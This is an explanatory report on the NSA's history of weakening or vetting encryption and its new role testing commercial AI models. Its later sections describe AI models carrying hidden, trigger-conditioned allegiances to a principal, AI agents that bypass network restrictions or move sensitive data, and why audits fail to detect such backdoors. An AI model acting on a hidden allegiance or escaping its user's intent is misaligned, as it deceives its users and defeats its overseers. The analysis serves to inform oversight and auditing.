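In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours by trying about 90 billion keys a second. The machine could search every 56-bit key in about nine days. It could have searched every key of the 48-bit length that the NSA had wanted in less than an hour, and every key of the original 64-bit length in about six and a half years.

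### The Clipper chip

On 16 April 1993 the Clinton administration announced a chip for encrypting telephone calls. The NSA had designed it so that police with a warrant could decrypt the calls. The government disclosed this openly and called the method *key escrow*, which means depositing a copy of a key with somebody else.

Each Clipper chip had its own permanent key. The government split a copy of that key into two parts, each useless without the other, and gave one to NIST and the other to the Treasury. At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit "law enforcement access field". This contained the key for that call, encrypted under the chip's permanent key, along with the chip's serial number and a 16-bit checksum. The chip encrypted the whole field under another key, common to all Clipper chips.

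Police who had recorded a call would use the common key to read the serial number, collect both parts of the permanent key and recover the key for the call. To stop users from leaving the field out, the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it received a field with a valid checksum.

The Clipper chip's encryption algorithm, Skipjack, was secret, and the manufacturer built the chip to resist reverse engineering. To reassure the public, the government let five outside cryptographers examine Skipjack, including Walter Tuchman, who had led IBM's work on DES. In July 1993 they reported no significant risk that a shortcut attack could break it. But they had only a few weeks and relied partly on the NSA's evaluation, and nobody else could repeat their work.

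In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the escrow system using a prototype card, without knowing how Skipjack worked. The field's 16-bit checksum had only 65,536 possible values, so about one random field in 65,536 would pass. His equipment took about 38 milliseconds to test each one, so finding a field that passed took about 42 minutes on average. A user could then send this fake field, and the receiving chip would accept it, but the police would learn nothing from it. The search was too slow for an ordinary telephone call but practical for stored files or email. The NSA replied that people who wanted to avoid surveillance would choose simpler methods.

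Blaze's attack defeated the part of Clipper that the NSA had designed for government eavesdropping, but left the user's secrecy intact. Few people bought Clipper telephones, and the government eventually abandoned the scheme.

In June 1998 the NSA declassified Skipjack. Biham, Shamir and Alex Biryukov soon found a theoretical attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds, but nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher. The five reviewers were right about the cipher's strength, but its security margin was smaller than their report suggested.

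### Crypto AG

The CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss manufacturer of cipher machines, in 1970 for $5.75 million. Unlike buyers of Clipper telephones, who knew that the government held a copy of the key, Crypto AG's customers did not know that they were buying from two intelligence services. Greg Miller of The Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF revealed this in February 2020, relying on a classified CIA history from 2004 and a German account from 2008.

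The CIA and the BND ran Crypto, and the NSA supplied much of the cryptography. The NSA was involved before the two agencies bought the company. Crypto's founder, Boris Hagelin, had agreed in the 1950s to sell his best machines only to countries that the US government approved. In 1967 the company released its first fully electronic model, the H-460, whose internal workings the NSA had designed. Crypto made secure versions for friendly governments and rigged versions for the rest.

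The NSA rigged the Crypto machines by weakening their algorithms, not by making them transmit their keys or building in a secret password. Its codebreakers could then sometimes do in seconds what would otherwise have taken months. The designers wanted weaknesses that ordinary statistical tests would not detect and that the company could pass off as mistakes if a customer found them. At times in the 1980s, Crypto machines accounted for about 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded.

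Some of Crypto's own engineers noticed something was wrong. Mengia Caflisch, whom the company hired in 1978, found weaknesses and designed a stronger algorithm. Crypto built 50 machines with it before managers stopped production. Customers had suspicions too. After the Falklands War in 1982, Argentina believed its machines had let the British read its messages. Crypto sent Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematician whom the intelligence services had recruited. He told the Argentines that the NSA had probably broken an old voice scrambler but that their main cipher machine was "unbreakable", and they kept using it.

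In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Buehler, a Crypto salesman who knew nothing about the arrangement, and held him for nine months. In 1995 The Baltimore Sun reported that the NSA had rigged the company's products, which Crypto denied. The BND had sold its share in 1993 because it feared exposure, but the CIA kept the company until 2018. By then more than 120 governments had bought Crypto's equipment, some over several decades, though the Soviet Union and China never did.

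The broadcasters and the Post published only extracts from the two histories. Spies writing about their own successes may exaggerate them, but the American and German accounts agree on the main facts. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry later in 2020 also found that Switzerland's intelligence service had known since 1993 that Crypto sold weak machines.

### Bullrun and the SIGINT Enabling Project

Owning one supplier worked when a few companies made most of the world's cipher machines. By the 2000s, encryption was built into ordinary software, chips and telephone networks, and the NSA could not buy every manufacturer. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe the other methods it tried.

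The SIGINT Enabling Project was a line in the intelligence agencies' secret budget. The NSA asked for $254.9 million for it in fiscal 2013, and total spending since 2011 had passed $800 million, according to The Guardian. The money was for work with American and foreign technology companies to "covertly influence and/or overtly leverage" the designs of their products. The listed aims included inserting vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems, influencing standards for public-key cryptography (the kind used to agree on keys over an open network), and shaping the worldwide market to make its products easier for the NSA to break.

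In its budget request, the NSA assured Congress that the security of the altered systems would remain intact "to the consumer and other adversaries". The agency was using the NOBUS belief to justify funding the project.

The codename Bullrun protected the NSA's most sensitive secret in this field, which was how much encryption it could defeat and how. Its methods included better codebreaking, stolen keys, cooperation from companies and tampering with designs. Staff with access were told not to ask or speculate about sources and methods. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, had a similar programme called Edgehill.

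The published pages do not identify the companies, products or standards. One goal for 2013 was to finish work on encryption chips for virtual private networks, but the maker's name is blacked out. The NSA kept such names at a higher level of classification, and the newspapers removed some details after officials asked them not to publish at all. The documents are strong evidence that the NSA intended to weaken commercial encryption and had the money to do it. They cannot establish that any particular product is weak, partly because a budget request lists goals as well as achievements. Dual EC remains the only standard that outsiders have convincingly matched to these descriptions.

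### The dispute over post-quantum encryption

Bullrun explains much of the distrust in a current argument about ML-KEM, the post-quantum standard for agreeing on keys that NIST issued in August 2024. The NSA did not design ML-KEM. The algorithm's security rests on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

Browsers and servers agree on keys through a protocol called Transport Layer Security (TLS). They can use ML-KEM alone or in a *hybrid* with an older elliptic-curve method. In a hybrid, each method produces a secret and the browser and server derive the final key from both, so an eavesdropper who records the connection has to break both methods to read it.

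The NSA does not consider the second method necessary. Its rules for national security systems, the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0, require ML-KEM-1024, the strongest version of ML-KEM. In its FAQ about the suite, the agency says it has confidence in the algorithms and will not require hybrids for security reasons. It accepts that some products may use hybrids for compatibility, but warns that they add complexity.

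#### The objections

The argument was most intense in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list, and the group's chairs decide whether there is "rough consensus". In April 2025 the chairs of the TLS group adopted a draft on using ML-KEM alone. Daniel J. Bernstein, who had co-written the history of Dual EC, began a series of appeals within days. The IETF's steering group asked for an independent evaluation of the adoption, and the evaluator supported the chairs in a message to participants (IETF, 2025). In a later appeal to the IETF, Bernstein accused the NSA of "trying to buy IETF endorsement of weakened cryptography".

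The technical objection, which does not depend on the NSA's motives, is that ML-KEM is young and somebody may find a weakness in it or in the software that runs it. That happened to SIKE, a once-promising post-quantum candidate that Google and Cloudflare tested in 2019 in a hybrid with an elliptic-curve method. In 2022 two Belgian researchers broke SIKE on an ordinary computer in about an hour, but the elliptic-curve half of the hybrid still protected the experiment's traffic.

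Hybrids also add very little overhead. *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* (Lee, 2026) puts it at 32 bytes and less than a millisecond of computing time. The cryptographers Nadim Kobeissi and Tanja Lange also opposed the draft. Lange feared that readers would see publication as endorsement, regardless of the label the IETF attached.

#### The replies

Supporters answered that the draft recommends nothing. Dukhovni (2026), in a message also titled *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, described it as a stable specification for people who have already chosen ML-KEM alone. Robert Relyea of the software company Red Hat agreed that hybrids are better, but told the IETF TLS mailing list (2026) that some of his customers would want ML-KEM alone despite his company's advice. Other supporters argue that the elliptic-curve half is useless against a future quantum computer,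 so secrets that must last for decades depend on ML-KEM in any case. That is true if such a computer arrives, but it does not address the concern that somebody will break ML-KEM with an ordinary computer first.

Another reply, from Salz (2025) in *NSA up to their old tricks*, was that the standalone draft had "seen zero uptake" while the hybrid was widely deployed. Williams (2025), in the same discussion, thought this missed the point because suppliers who want government contracts have to follow the NSA's rules. Williams's argument has become stronger as the deadline approaches. The NSA (2026) reminded suppliers in October that from 2027 all new commercial products for national security systems must support quantum-resistant algorithms. A manufacturer that builds a standalone mode for the government may well sell the same product to other customers.

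Participants on the IETF TLS mailing list disagreed about whether the NSA follows its own advice. One pointed out that NSA guidance for protecting classified data with commercial products calls for two encrypted tunnels, one inside the other. Another replied that the guidance requires the tunnels to come from different vendors but not to use different algorithms. If so, the NSA trusts the algorithms and uses the second tunnel to guard against faulty products.

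#### How the chairs counted

The chairs found no consensus to publish after their first call for final objections, which ended in late 2025. They held a second call in February 2026 and a third from 24 June to 8 July. During the third, Mike Jenkins of the NSA supported publication. Bernstein complained on his website, cr.yp.to (2026), that Jenkins had never posted to the list before, and accused the agency of "packing the room". IETF rules allow newcomers, and on the same page Bernstein urged his readers to join the list and object.

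On 19 July the chairs declared rough consensus, putting support at "roughly 7/10" among established participants and people with proven expertise. When a European Commission official asked how they had weighed the responses, they declined to give further analysis. Ivezic (2026), in *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call*, thought the outcome defensible but criticised the chairs for publishing a fraction that nobody could reproduce. That seems fair, particularly since the revised draft cites work on Dual EC by Checkoway and his colleagues in a warning about exposing raw random numbers.

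The IETF had meanwhile made its preference for the hybrid approach fairly clear. It put the main hybrid on its standards track and marked it as recommended. The standalone draft was to be informational only, marked to show that the IETF takes no position on its suitability. Melnikov's security review of 12 August, *draft-ietf-tls-mlkem-09 ietf last call Secdir review*, rated the standalone draft "Ready". The comment period closed the next day, which left the decision to the steering group. Press reports on the NSA's post-quantum advice in December do not mention an outcome.

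#### December 2026

That advice was less one-sided than the earlier dispute might suggest. According to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*, the NSA pointed organisations to hybrid key exchange and restated its requirement for ML-KEM-1024. The two are compatible because one of the hybrids in the IESG's approval notice, *Protocol Action*, contains ML-KEM-1024.

The discoveries that prompted the NSA's advice have also strengthened the case for hybrids. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a cryptographer at MIT, recommended hybrid schemes after Anthropic's results cast some doubt on lattice mathematics, according to the Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns*. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had not been told what the undisclosed discoveries were, but it assumed that a well-funded state might now be able to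 break at least one widely used older method. It still prefers a hybrid. Doubts about both lattice-based and older methods make it harder to justify relying on either alone.

Nobody has produced evidence that the NSA knows of a weakness in ML-KEM. An international team, largely of academics, designed the algorithm, and it survived years of public attack in NIST's competition. It has no counterpart to the unexplained point *Q* in Dual EC, because each user's software derives the large public table of numbers from a fresh random seed by a published method. The NSA also requires ML-KEM for America's own secrets, but this should reassure people only a little, since the agency said it wanted Dual EC for its own use too.

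### What outsiders could check

The time it took outsiders to learn the truth varied from no time at all to half a century.

| Design | What the NSA did | What outsiders could examine | When they could tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES key | Pressed for a shorter one | The full algorithm | Immediately |
| DES tables | Helped to strengthen them | The full algorithm, without the reasons for it | After about 15 years |
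| Clipper escrow | Built in access for police | A public description and working chips | Immediately; Blaze found the flaw in about a year |
| Skipjack | Designed a sound cipher | Nothing, apart from five invited reviewers | After five years |
| Crypto AG machines | Weakened the versions for selected buyers | The machines, but not the reasons for their design | After 53 years, though suspicions arose much earlier |

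Crypto AG could sell secure machines to allies and weak ones to intelligence targets. DES had to serve both American banks and foreign governments, so the NSA's defensive and offensive aims shaped the same product. Its strong substitution tables (S-boxes) protected against rivals who might know about differential cryptanalysis, which was then secret, while its short 56-bit key allowed anyone with enough money to break it by brute force. Very few organisations besides the NSA could afford to do so in the 1970s, but by 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, could.

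Outsiders did not always understand a published design immediately. With DES, they could see that the key was short, but many also wrongly suspected the tables, which the NSA had helped to improve. They could correct this mistake later because the tables had been public all along.

When a design was secret, buyers had to rely on an expert's word. The five reviewers correctly assured the public that Skipjack was sound, while Widman told the Argentines that their cipher machine was unbreakable, knowing that it was not. Neither the public nor the Argentines could check what they were told.

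## From certifying products to testing AI models

Government buyers of security products can look for a certificate showing that a laboratory has tested the product against published requirements, so they seldom have to trust one visiting expert, as Argentina did with its cipher machines. The NSA runs the American certification scheme. It has no comparable scheme for AI models, but since June 2026 it has had a leading role in testing how well they can hack.

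### How the NSA certifies commercial products

The NSA and NIST founded the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) in 1997, and the NSA now runs it. NIAP applies the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, has long required agencies to choose commercial security products for national security systems from NIAP's list of evaluated products. A company that wants to sell the Pentagon firewalls for these systems therefore needs to get them listed.

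For each type of product, NIAP publishes a *protection profile*, which sets out the security requirements and how to test each one. The manufacturer writes a *security target*, which describes how its product meets them, and pays a private laboratory accredited by NIST to test the product. For a firewall or router, the laboratory might alter a software update to see whether the device refuses it, or present an expired digital certificate to see whether the device still connects. The laboratory also searches public databases for known flaws in the product. NIAP's reviewers check the laboratory's reports and, if satisfied, list the product, normally for two years.

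A NIAP certificate means that a laboratory found that one version of a product, in one configuration, met the requirements. Under its standard wording, the certificate is not an endorsement by the US government and carries no warranty. It also doesn't mean that the product is free of flaws, or that the manufacturer put nothing in it beyond what the security target describes. If a manufacturer hid a second password in a certified firewall, the laboratory would find it only if one of the prescribed tests happened to reveal it.

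Older evaluations examined products more closely in some respects. Until about 2010, manufacturers could choose among seven assurance levels. At the fourth level, the laboratory studied the product's design and read a sample of its source code. These evaluations were slow and expensive, and different laboratories could reach different results. The protection profiles made testing faster and easier to repeat, but a laboratory can now usually complete an evaluation without seeing the source code.

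The NSA examines the design of the special encryption equipment that protects the most sensitive classified information. A commercial AI model would be more like the firewall, because a private company makes it, customers worldwide use it, and an examiner sees only as much of it as the company agrees to show.

### The certificates on Juniper's firewalls

Juniper's compromised firewalls had government certificates. The company's data sheets for firewalls running ScreenOS advertised a Common Criteria certificate at the fourth assurance level and a validation under FIPS 140-2, the federal standard for cryptographic equipment. NIAP awards Common Criteria certificates in the United States, as do other countries' schemes elsewhere. NIST ran the FIPS programme jointly with the Canadian government.

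For a FIPS validation, a laboratory tests each cryptographic algorithm separately by giving it a fixed input and comparing the output with the known correct answer. Juniper's certification papers listed the older of its two random number generators, which should have disguised the output of Dual EC, as the approved source of random numbers. That generator worked correctly, but the finished firewall never ran it because of the shared counter, and testing the generator alone could not reveal this.

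The Common Criteria evaluation covered more of the product, including its design and some of its source code. But the standard explicitly excludes assessing the quality of cryptographic algorithms, and evaluators generally leave that to the separate cryptographic tests. The mistake was in the code connecting the two generators, where both examinations could easily miss it.

Certificates also apply only to particular releases. The intruder's constant first reached customers in ScreenOS 6.2.0r15 and 6.3.0r12, maintenance releases that owners install to fix bugs. An owner who kept an older, certified release would have avoided the intruder's change but also missed the bug fixes. Retesting the new releases would probably not have caught the change, since the intruder had adjusted the self-test to match it.

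NIAP's 2012 profile for network devices listed Dual EC among the generators that a certified product could use, five years after Shumow and Ferguson had publicly explained the back door. NIAP's staff were following a NIST standard then in force, so the listing is not evidence of bad faith. But the NSA had supplied the algorithm and also ran the certification scheme that accepted it, so the certificate did not give buyers an independent opinion of the algorithm.

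### The AI Security Center

General Nakasone announced the AI Security Center in September 2023, a few months before he stepped down as director, and placed it in the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. According to the NSA's web page for the unit, *Super Intelligence Security Center*, the center's purpose is to promote the secure development and use of AI in national security systems and among military suppliers. Its staff look for weaknesses in AI systems, build partnerships with industry and outside experts, and develop advice on good practice.

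On the same page, the NSA defines security for AI as protecting systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". A model with a hidden allegiance has surely learned the wrong thing. But the NSA then describes the dangers as digital attacks, theft and damage. That description covers an outsider who plants an allegiance by tampering with a company's training data, but not a company that plants one in its own model, because nobody has attacked the company's system. The charter of the equities process has a similar gap.

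#### Its legal mandate

In a national security memorandum of 24 October 2024, President Biden gave the NSA 120 days to develop, through the center, a way to run rapid classified tests of how much AI models could help with cyberattacks. He made the AI Safety Institute, a civilian unit in the Commerce Department, the main point of contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing.

In January 2025 Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, which was separate from Biden's memorandum. Trump's June 2026 memorandum on national security AI addresses many of the same issues as Biden's, and his executive order of the same month gives the NSA a similar testing task. The center's 2024 tasks therefore seem superseded in practice, whatever their formal status.

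The center also has a basis in statute, independent of any president's memorandum. In December 2024 Congress wrote it into section 6504 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025, which remains in force. The center's functions under the act include developing guidance against attacks on AI systems and promoting secure practices among those who run national security systems, but not certifying models.

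The center's new name came from an order Trump signed on 29 September 2026, directing executive agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". MeriTalk's *Trump’s AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience* reported that the order covers websites, reports and other non-statutory material, and applies the existing legal definition of AI to the new term. The new name therefore gave the center no new duties, and its name in the statute is still the Artificial Intelligence Security Center.

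#### Its published guidance

The center has so far published only advice. In April 2024 it issued guidance with American and allied agencies on deploying AI systems securely, aimed mainly at organisations that run models somebody else developed. In May 2025 it published a paper on protecting the data used to train and operate AI systems. The paper recommends measures such as tracking where data came from and using digital signatures to detect changes. These would make it harder for an outsider to plant an allegiance in a model by adding poisoned examples, but would do little to stop the model's own developer from doing so.

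In October 2026 the center joined other agencies in publishing ten practices for handling "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant action outside its user's intent. The NSA's (2026) examples include agents that bypass network restrictions, move sensitive data or break into other systems. A model with a hidden allegiance might do any of these things. It might also give slanted advice while staying within its permissions, which would not cause a control incident.

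### The tests under Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of Trump's order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals with commercial AI models. He gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up two things in consultation with other officials.

One is a classified benchmarking process to assess the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models. The officials were to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director then determines which models meet the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others in the Department of War. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

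The other is a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the company and the government choose together. The general public may have to wait longer. The framework is also to contain rules on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and the government's use of the models.

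Under section 3(c) of Trump's order, nothing in section 3 authorises the government to require a licence or advance approval before a company develops or releases a model. The NSA director can put a model in the covered category, but the order gives him no power to keep it off the market.

The director's new power is still unusual. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out in its analysis of the order that an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body such as NIST, makes the final determination about a commercial product. NIST's director takes part in the consultations on setting up the process but is not among the officials whom the NSA director must consult about a particular model. The Computer Security Act of 1987 gave NIST the leading role for civilian computers. The order does not alter that law, which concerns the government's own systems, but it roughly reverses the two agencies'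 roles for AI models.

The order names the NSA's director but does not mention the AI Security Center. The center would be a natural place to run the tests, but no official has said publicly that it runs them.

#### Hacking ability and allegiance

Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, describes these tests as assessing frontier models' hacking ability before their wider public release. The tasks are secret, but similar public benchmarks give a model a faulty program or a small practice network and record whether it can break in.

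Suppose two models each try to break into the same 100 practice computers, and each succeeds with 40. One of them also has a hidden allegiance like the one Lamerton and Roger trained, which appears only when a user with extreme views could help a particular politician. None of the 100 exercises involves a conversation about that politician, so the allegiance doesn't appear and the examiners have no reason to suspect it.

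A model that is bad at hacking can still have a hidden allegiance. Tilting a foreign ministry's drafts or recommending one company's products takes persuasive prose and some knowledge of the reader, and a model that does this may be unable to break into anything. It would then fall below the threshold and receive no designation. A model with a hidden allegiance is more dangerous if it is also good at hacking, so the benchmark can help show which models most need a separate test for allegiance, but it cannot replace that test.

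A "covered frontier model" designation identifies a model as powerful enough to need special handling, and is not a mark of approval. Falling below the threshold is also a weak endorsement, because it means only that the NSA does not consider the model exceptionally good at hacking.

| | NIAP certificate | Test under Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Security functions of a product | Hacking ability of an AI model |
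| Requirements | Public | Classified |
| Tester | Private laboratory, paid by the manufacturer | Federal government |
| Result | A place on a public list | A designation, with no duty to publish it |
| Participation | Normally necessary for sales to national security systems | Voluntary |

### The framework in operation

A White House official said on 3 August 2026 that the framework had been ready by its 1 August deadline. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that these companies and Meta had not seen the framework's details before a meeting with officials on 4 August. Both reports could be accurate if officials had not shared the final version.

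The government decided not to publish the framework, although the order makes only the benchmarking process secret. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026) that only participating companies would receive the details. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was unclear, among other things, which models the framework covers and who may see it.

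In August the White House told major developers that the programme would not include *open-weight* models, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and the makers of open-weight models publish them for anyone to download and modify. The NSA can examine such a model without the maker's permission after its release, but the programme gives it no earlier access. A foreign service could also download the model, plant an allegiance in it and distribute the altered copy, which a pre-release test of the original would not detect.

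Officials continued to discuss pre-release testing in mid-November, at a White House meeting of the administration's AI task force. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk, relaying a Bloomberg report, described the testing as still voluntary. By early December, no public account had named a model the NSA director had designated or a company that had given the government access under the framework.

#### How voluntary the arrangement is

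Conner disputes the word "voluntary". In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he cites two episodes before the framework was finished. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic had to keep foreign nationals from using the models, and it complied by disabling them for all its customers. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared the general launch on 8 July.

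Conner works for a think tank that is hostile to the administration, and OpenAI may have had reasons of its own to agree. Still, his main facts come from the government's actions and OpenAI's public statements. Section 3(c) says only that section 3 creates no power to license models, so the government can still use export controls or its position as a customer to pressure a company. A developer that has watched Anthropic temporarily lose its customers may well volunteer.

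Even so, participation was uneven. Hale (2026) reports in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that in June the White House was urging Meta to join a voluntary review to which OpenAI, Google and others were already submitting models.

#### The White House accord

The order is easily confused with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. Under the accord, the companies monitor their own models and pay outside auditors to check them. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

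These controls are to cover the "alignment" of models, which broadly means whether a model does what its developers and users intend. Alignment is more closely related to hidden allegiance than a hacking benchmark is. But the published example is about models that enter computer systems in unexpected ways, and the announcement gave the NSA no role in the audits.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

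NIST's AI Safety Institute, which Biden had chosen as the companies' main contact, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. After Trump's order on terminology, it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but the older abbreviation is still more familiar.

CAISI tests models under its own agreements with companies, which predate Trump's order. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to give CAISI access to major new models before and after release. In May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. By then it had carried out more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

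Companies sometimes give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safety restrictions. This helps examiners measure how much harm a model could do, because a model's refusal to write an attack reveals little about whether it could write one. But it would be a drawback in a test of allegiance. The company may have trained the public version further after making the test version, and either version could have an allegiance that the other lacks, so the examiners would need the exact model that customers use.

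CAISI has also done limited testing of whose views a model favours. In September 2025 it published an evaluation which found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated inaccurate narratives favoured by the Chinese Communist Party about four times as often as the American models in the comparison. Anyone could find this slant by asking the right political questions. Such questions may not expose a hidden allegiance, because whoever planted it will have tried to prevent that.

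The NSA already contributes to this civilian work through a task force on testing AI for national security risks, which the AI Safety Institute set up in November 2024 and CAISI now chairs. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The members develop tests and run exercises in attacking AI systems together. The NSA is only one of several members there, whereas Trump's order gives its director the final decision.

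CAISI seems to have lost influence since the order. In June, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told it to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while they implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* linked this to a dispute inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026), an analysis of the September accord, called the institute a "bit player" and noted that Britain has a far larger equivalent. Even so, of the two American testers, only CAISI has regularly published its findings.

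### Senator Warner's bill and others

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, has proposed making early access compulsory. His bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), would require a company to give the AI Security Center access to a frontier model at least 21 days before putting it on the market. The company would have to hand over the model's weights and the configuration files and software needed to run it.

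With the weights, the NSA could do much more than ask the model questions. It could run the model on its own computers as often as it liked, without the company watching, and study the calculations that lead to an answer. It could also keep a copy unless something prevented it, and the provision on access sets no deadline for returning or deleting it.

Under the bill, a company that broke the access rule would have seven days to withdraw its model and give the NSA access. If it did not, it would be fined at least $100,000 for every day the model was on the market without "voluntary security guidance" from the agency. The company would not have to follow the guidance, but the fines would depend on whether the company had received it. If the NSA were slow to produce the guidance, a company might have to wait for it much as it would for a permit.

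The NSA would use that document to warn a company about security threats to its model, or about ways foreign powers could use the model for hacking, weapons design or surveillance, so it would still not be a pass. Warner defines an AI security vulnerability as a weakness that a third party could exploit without authorisation, and he lists poisoning training data among the techniques. A trigger planted by an outsider would fit that definition, but an allegiance that the developer had planted for its own benefit probably would not, since no third party is needed to exploit it.

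Warner would also have the NSA set up a secure test-bed where outside researchers and operators of critical infrastructure could examine models before release. The agency could limit what researchers published only as needed to protect classified or proprietary information. NIST would host a separate board of outside experts and members from several agencies, including the NSA, to develop tests and good practice. The draft needs some revision because it tells the NSA to use resources provided under Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump has revoked.

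Other proposals would leave the NSA with a smaller role or none. The Congressional Research Service mentions the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft of a Great American Artificial Intelligence Act with provisions on security testing. Conner cites the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which he considers early attempts at rules for the most advanced models. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

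### The NSA as a user of the models

The NSA tests AI models for the government and also wants to use them for its own work. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August 2026, "We want access to all the models," and added that the agency would take advantage of that access. He did not say which companies had agreed or whether any had provided an unreleased model. Defense One pointed out that "access" could mean using a company's online service, running a copy on government computers, or testing a model's effect on classified networks.

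Anthropic's Mythos is the best-documented example. Current and former officials told The New York Times, in a report summarised by Defense One, that the NSA was experimentally using versions of Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The reports describe a test of Mythos's abilities and do not establish that the agency has used it to break into a foreign network. But the NSA values a weakness in a foreign network mainly because its own hackers might use it.

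A US official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems within hours, during tests Anthropic ran with American intelligence agencies (*Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). The official added that this did not mean Mythos could exploit them in that time. Warner had told the Senate, citing General Rudd, that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. The official's account is more careful because it separates finding flaws from exploiting them, which is harder.

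Neither account reveals whether the flaws were in commercial products. Because agencies have to choose certified products for such systems, some of the affected software may well have had a NIAP certificate. If so, the certificates were not necessarily wrong, since the laboratories had tested only the requirements in the profiles. If hospitals or foreign ministries use the same products, the government would have to decide, through the equities process, whether to disclose each flaw so that it can be fixed or keep it secret for intelligence use.

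The NSA therefore has several interests in a model like Mythos. It judges which models count as covered, so it should want to describe the model's abilities accurately. Its defenders want to use the model to repair American systems, and its hackers want the best tool available. All of this work depends on the company that makes the model. Parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 during the dispute over export controls, which the administration has since resolved. In the memorandum on national security AI, Trump told agencies to obtain models from several suppliers, which should reduce this dependence. But only a few companies make frontier models, and the NSA would have to consider its own supply before publicly accusing one of them of planting a hidden allegiance in its model.

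Early access under Executive Order 14409 could bring these interests even closer together. For up to 30 days, the government might have a model that finds flaws better than anything available to its adversaries or the makers of the flawed products. Trump told officials to set terms in the framework for the government's use of such models, and those terms could confine the NSA to testing. The terms are unpublished, so outsiders do not know whether the agency may also use a company's submitted model to look for ways into a foreign network.

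## What tests for hidden allegiance can and cannot show

An examiner who has a commercial model for up to 30 days, as the NSA might under the voluntary framework, could spend the time looking for a hidden allegiance instead of measuring how well the model hacks. The examiner would be looking for a difference in behaviour. Lamerton and Roger define the narrow kind of loyalty they studied as a measurable rise in the probability that a model's answers favour its principal, which occurs only when a certain condition is present. For a principal *A* and a condition *c*, the quantity of interest is

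P(answer favours *A*, given *c*, in the suspect model) − P(answer favours *A*, given *c*, in a clean model)

Estimating this difference would be routine for an auditor who knew *A* and *c* and had a clean version of the model, but an auditor of a commercial model normally has none of the three.

### Why an allegiance is harder to find than a software flaw

The error in the router is in particular lines of code, and anyone who knows about it can confirm it with a single test message. A language model's behaviour instead comes from billions of weights acting together, and nobody can detect an allegiance by inspecting them.

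The allegiance also appears only in some circumstances. If one test conversation in 10,000 creates those circumstances, an auditor who holds 1,000 conversations has about a 90 percent chance of never creating them (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90).

An auditor can deliberately test likely conditions and principals, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A model might serve a politician, a company, a government or one of its developer's employees. Testing 200 candidate principals in 50 situations, with 20 conversations for each pair, takes 200,000 conversations, and the right pair may still not be among those tested. Lamerton and Roger thought a full search would take too many resources even for a moderately broad set of candidates.

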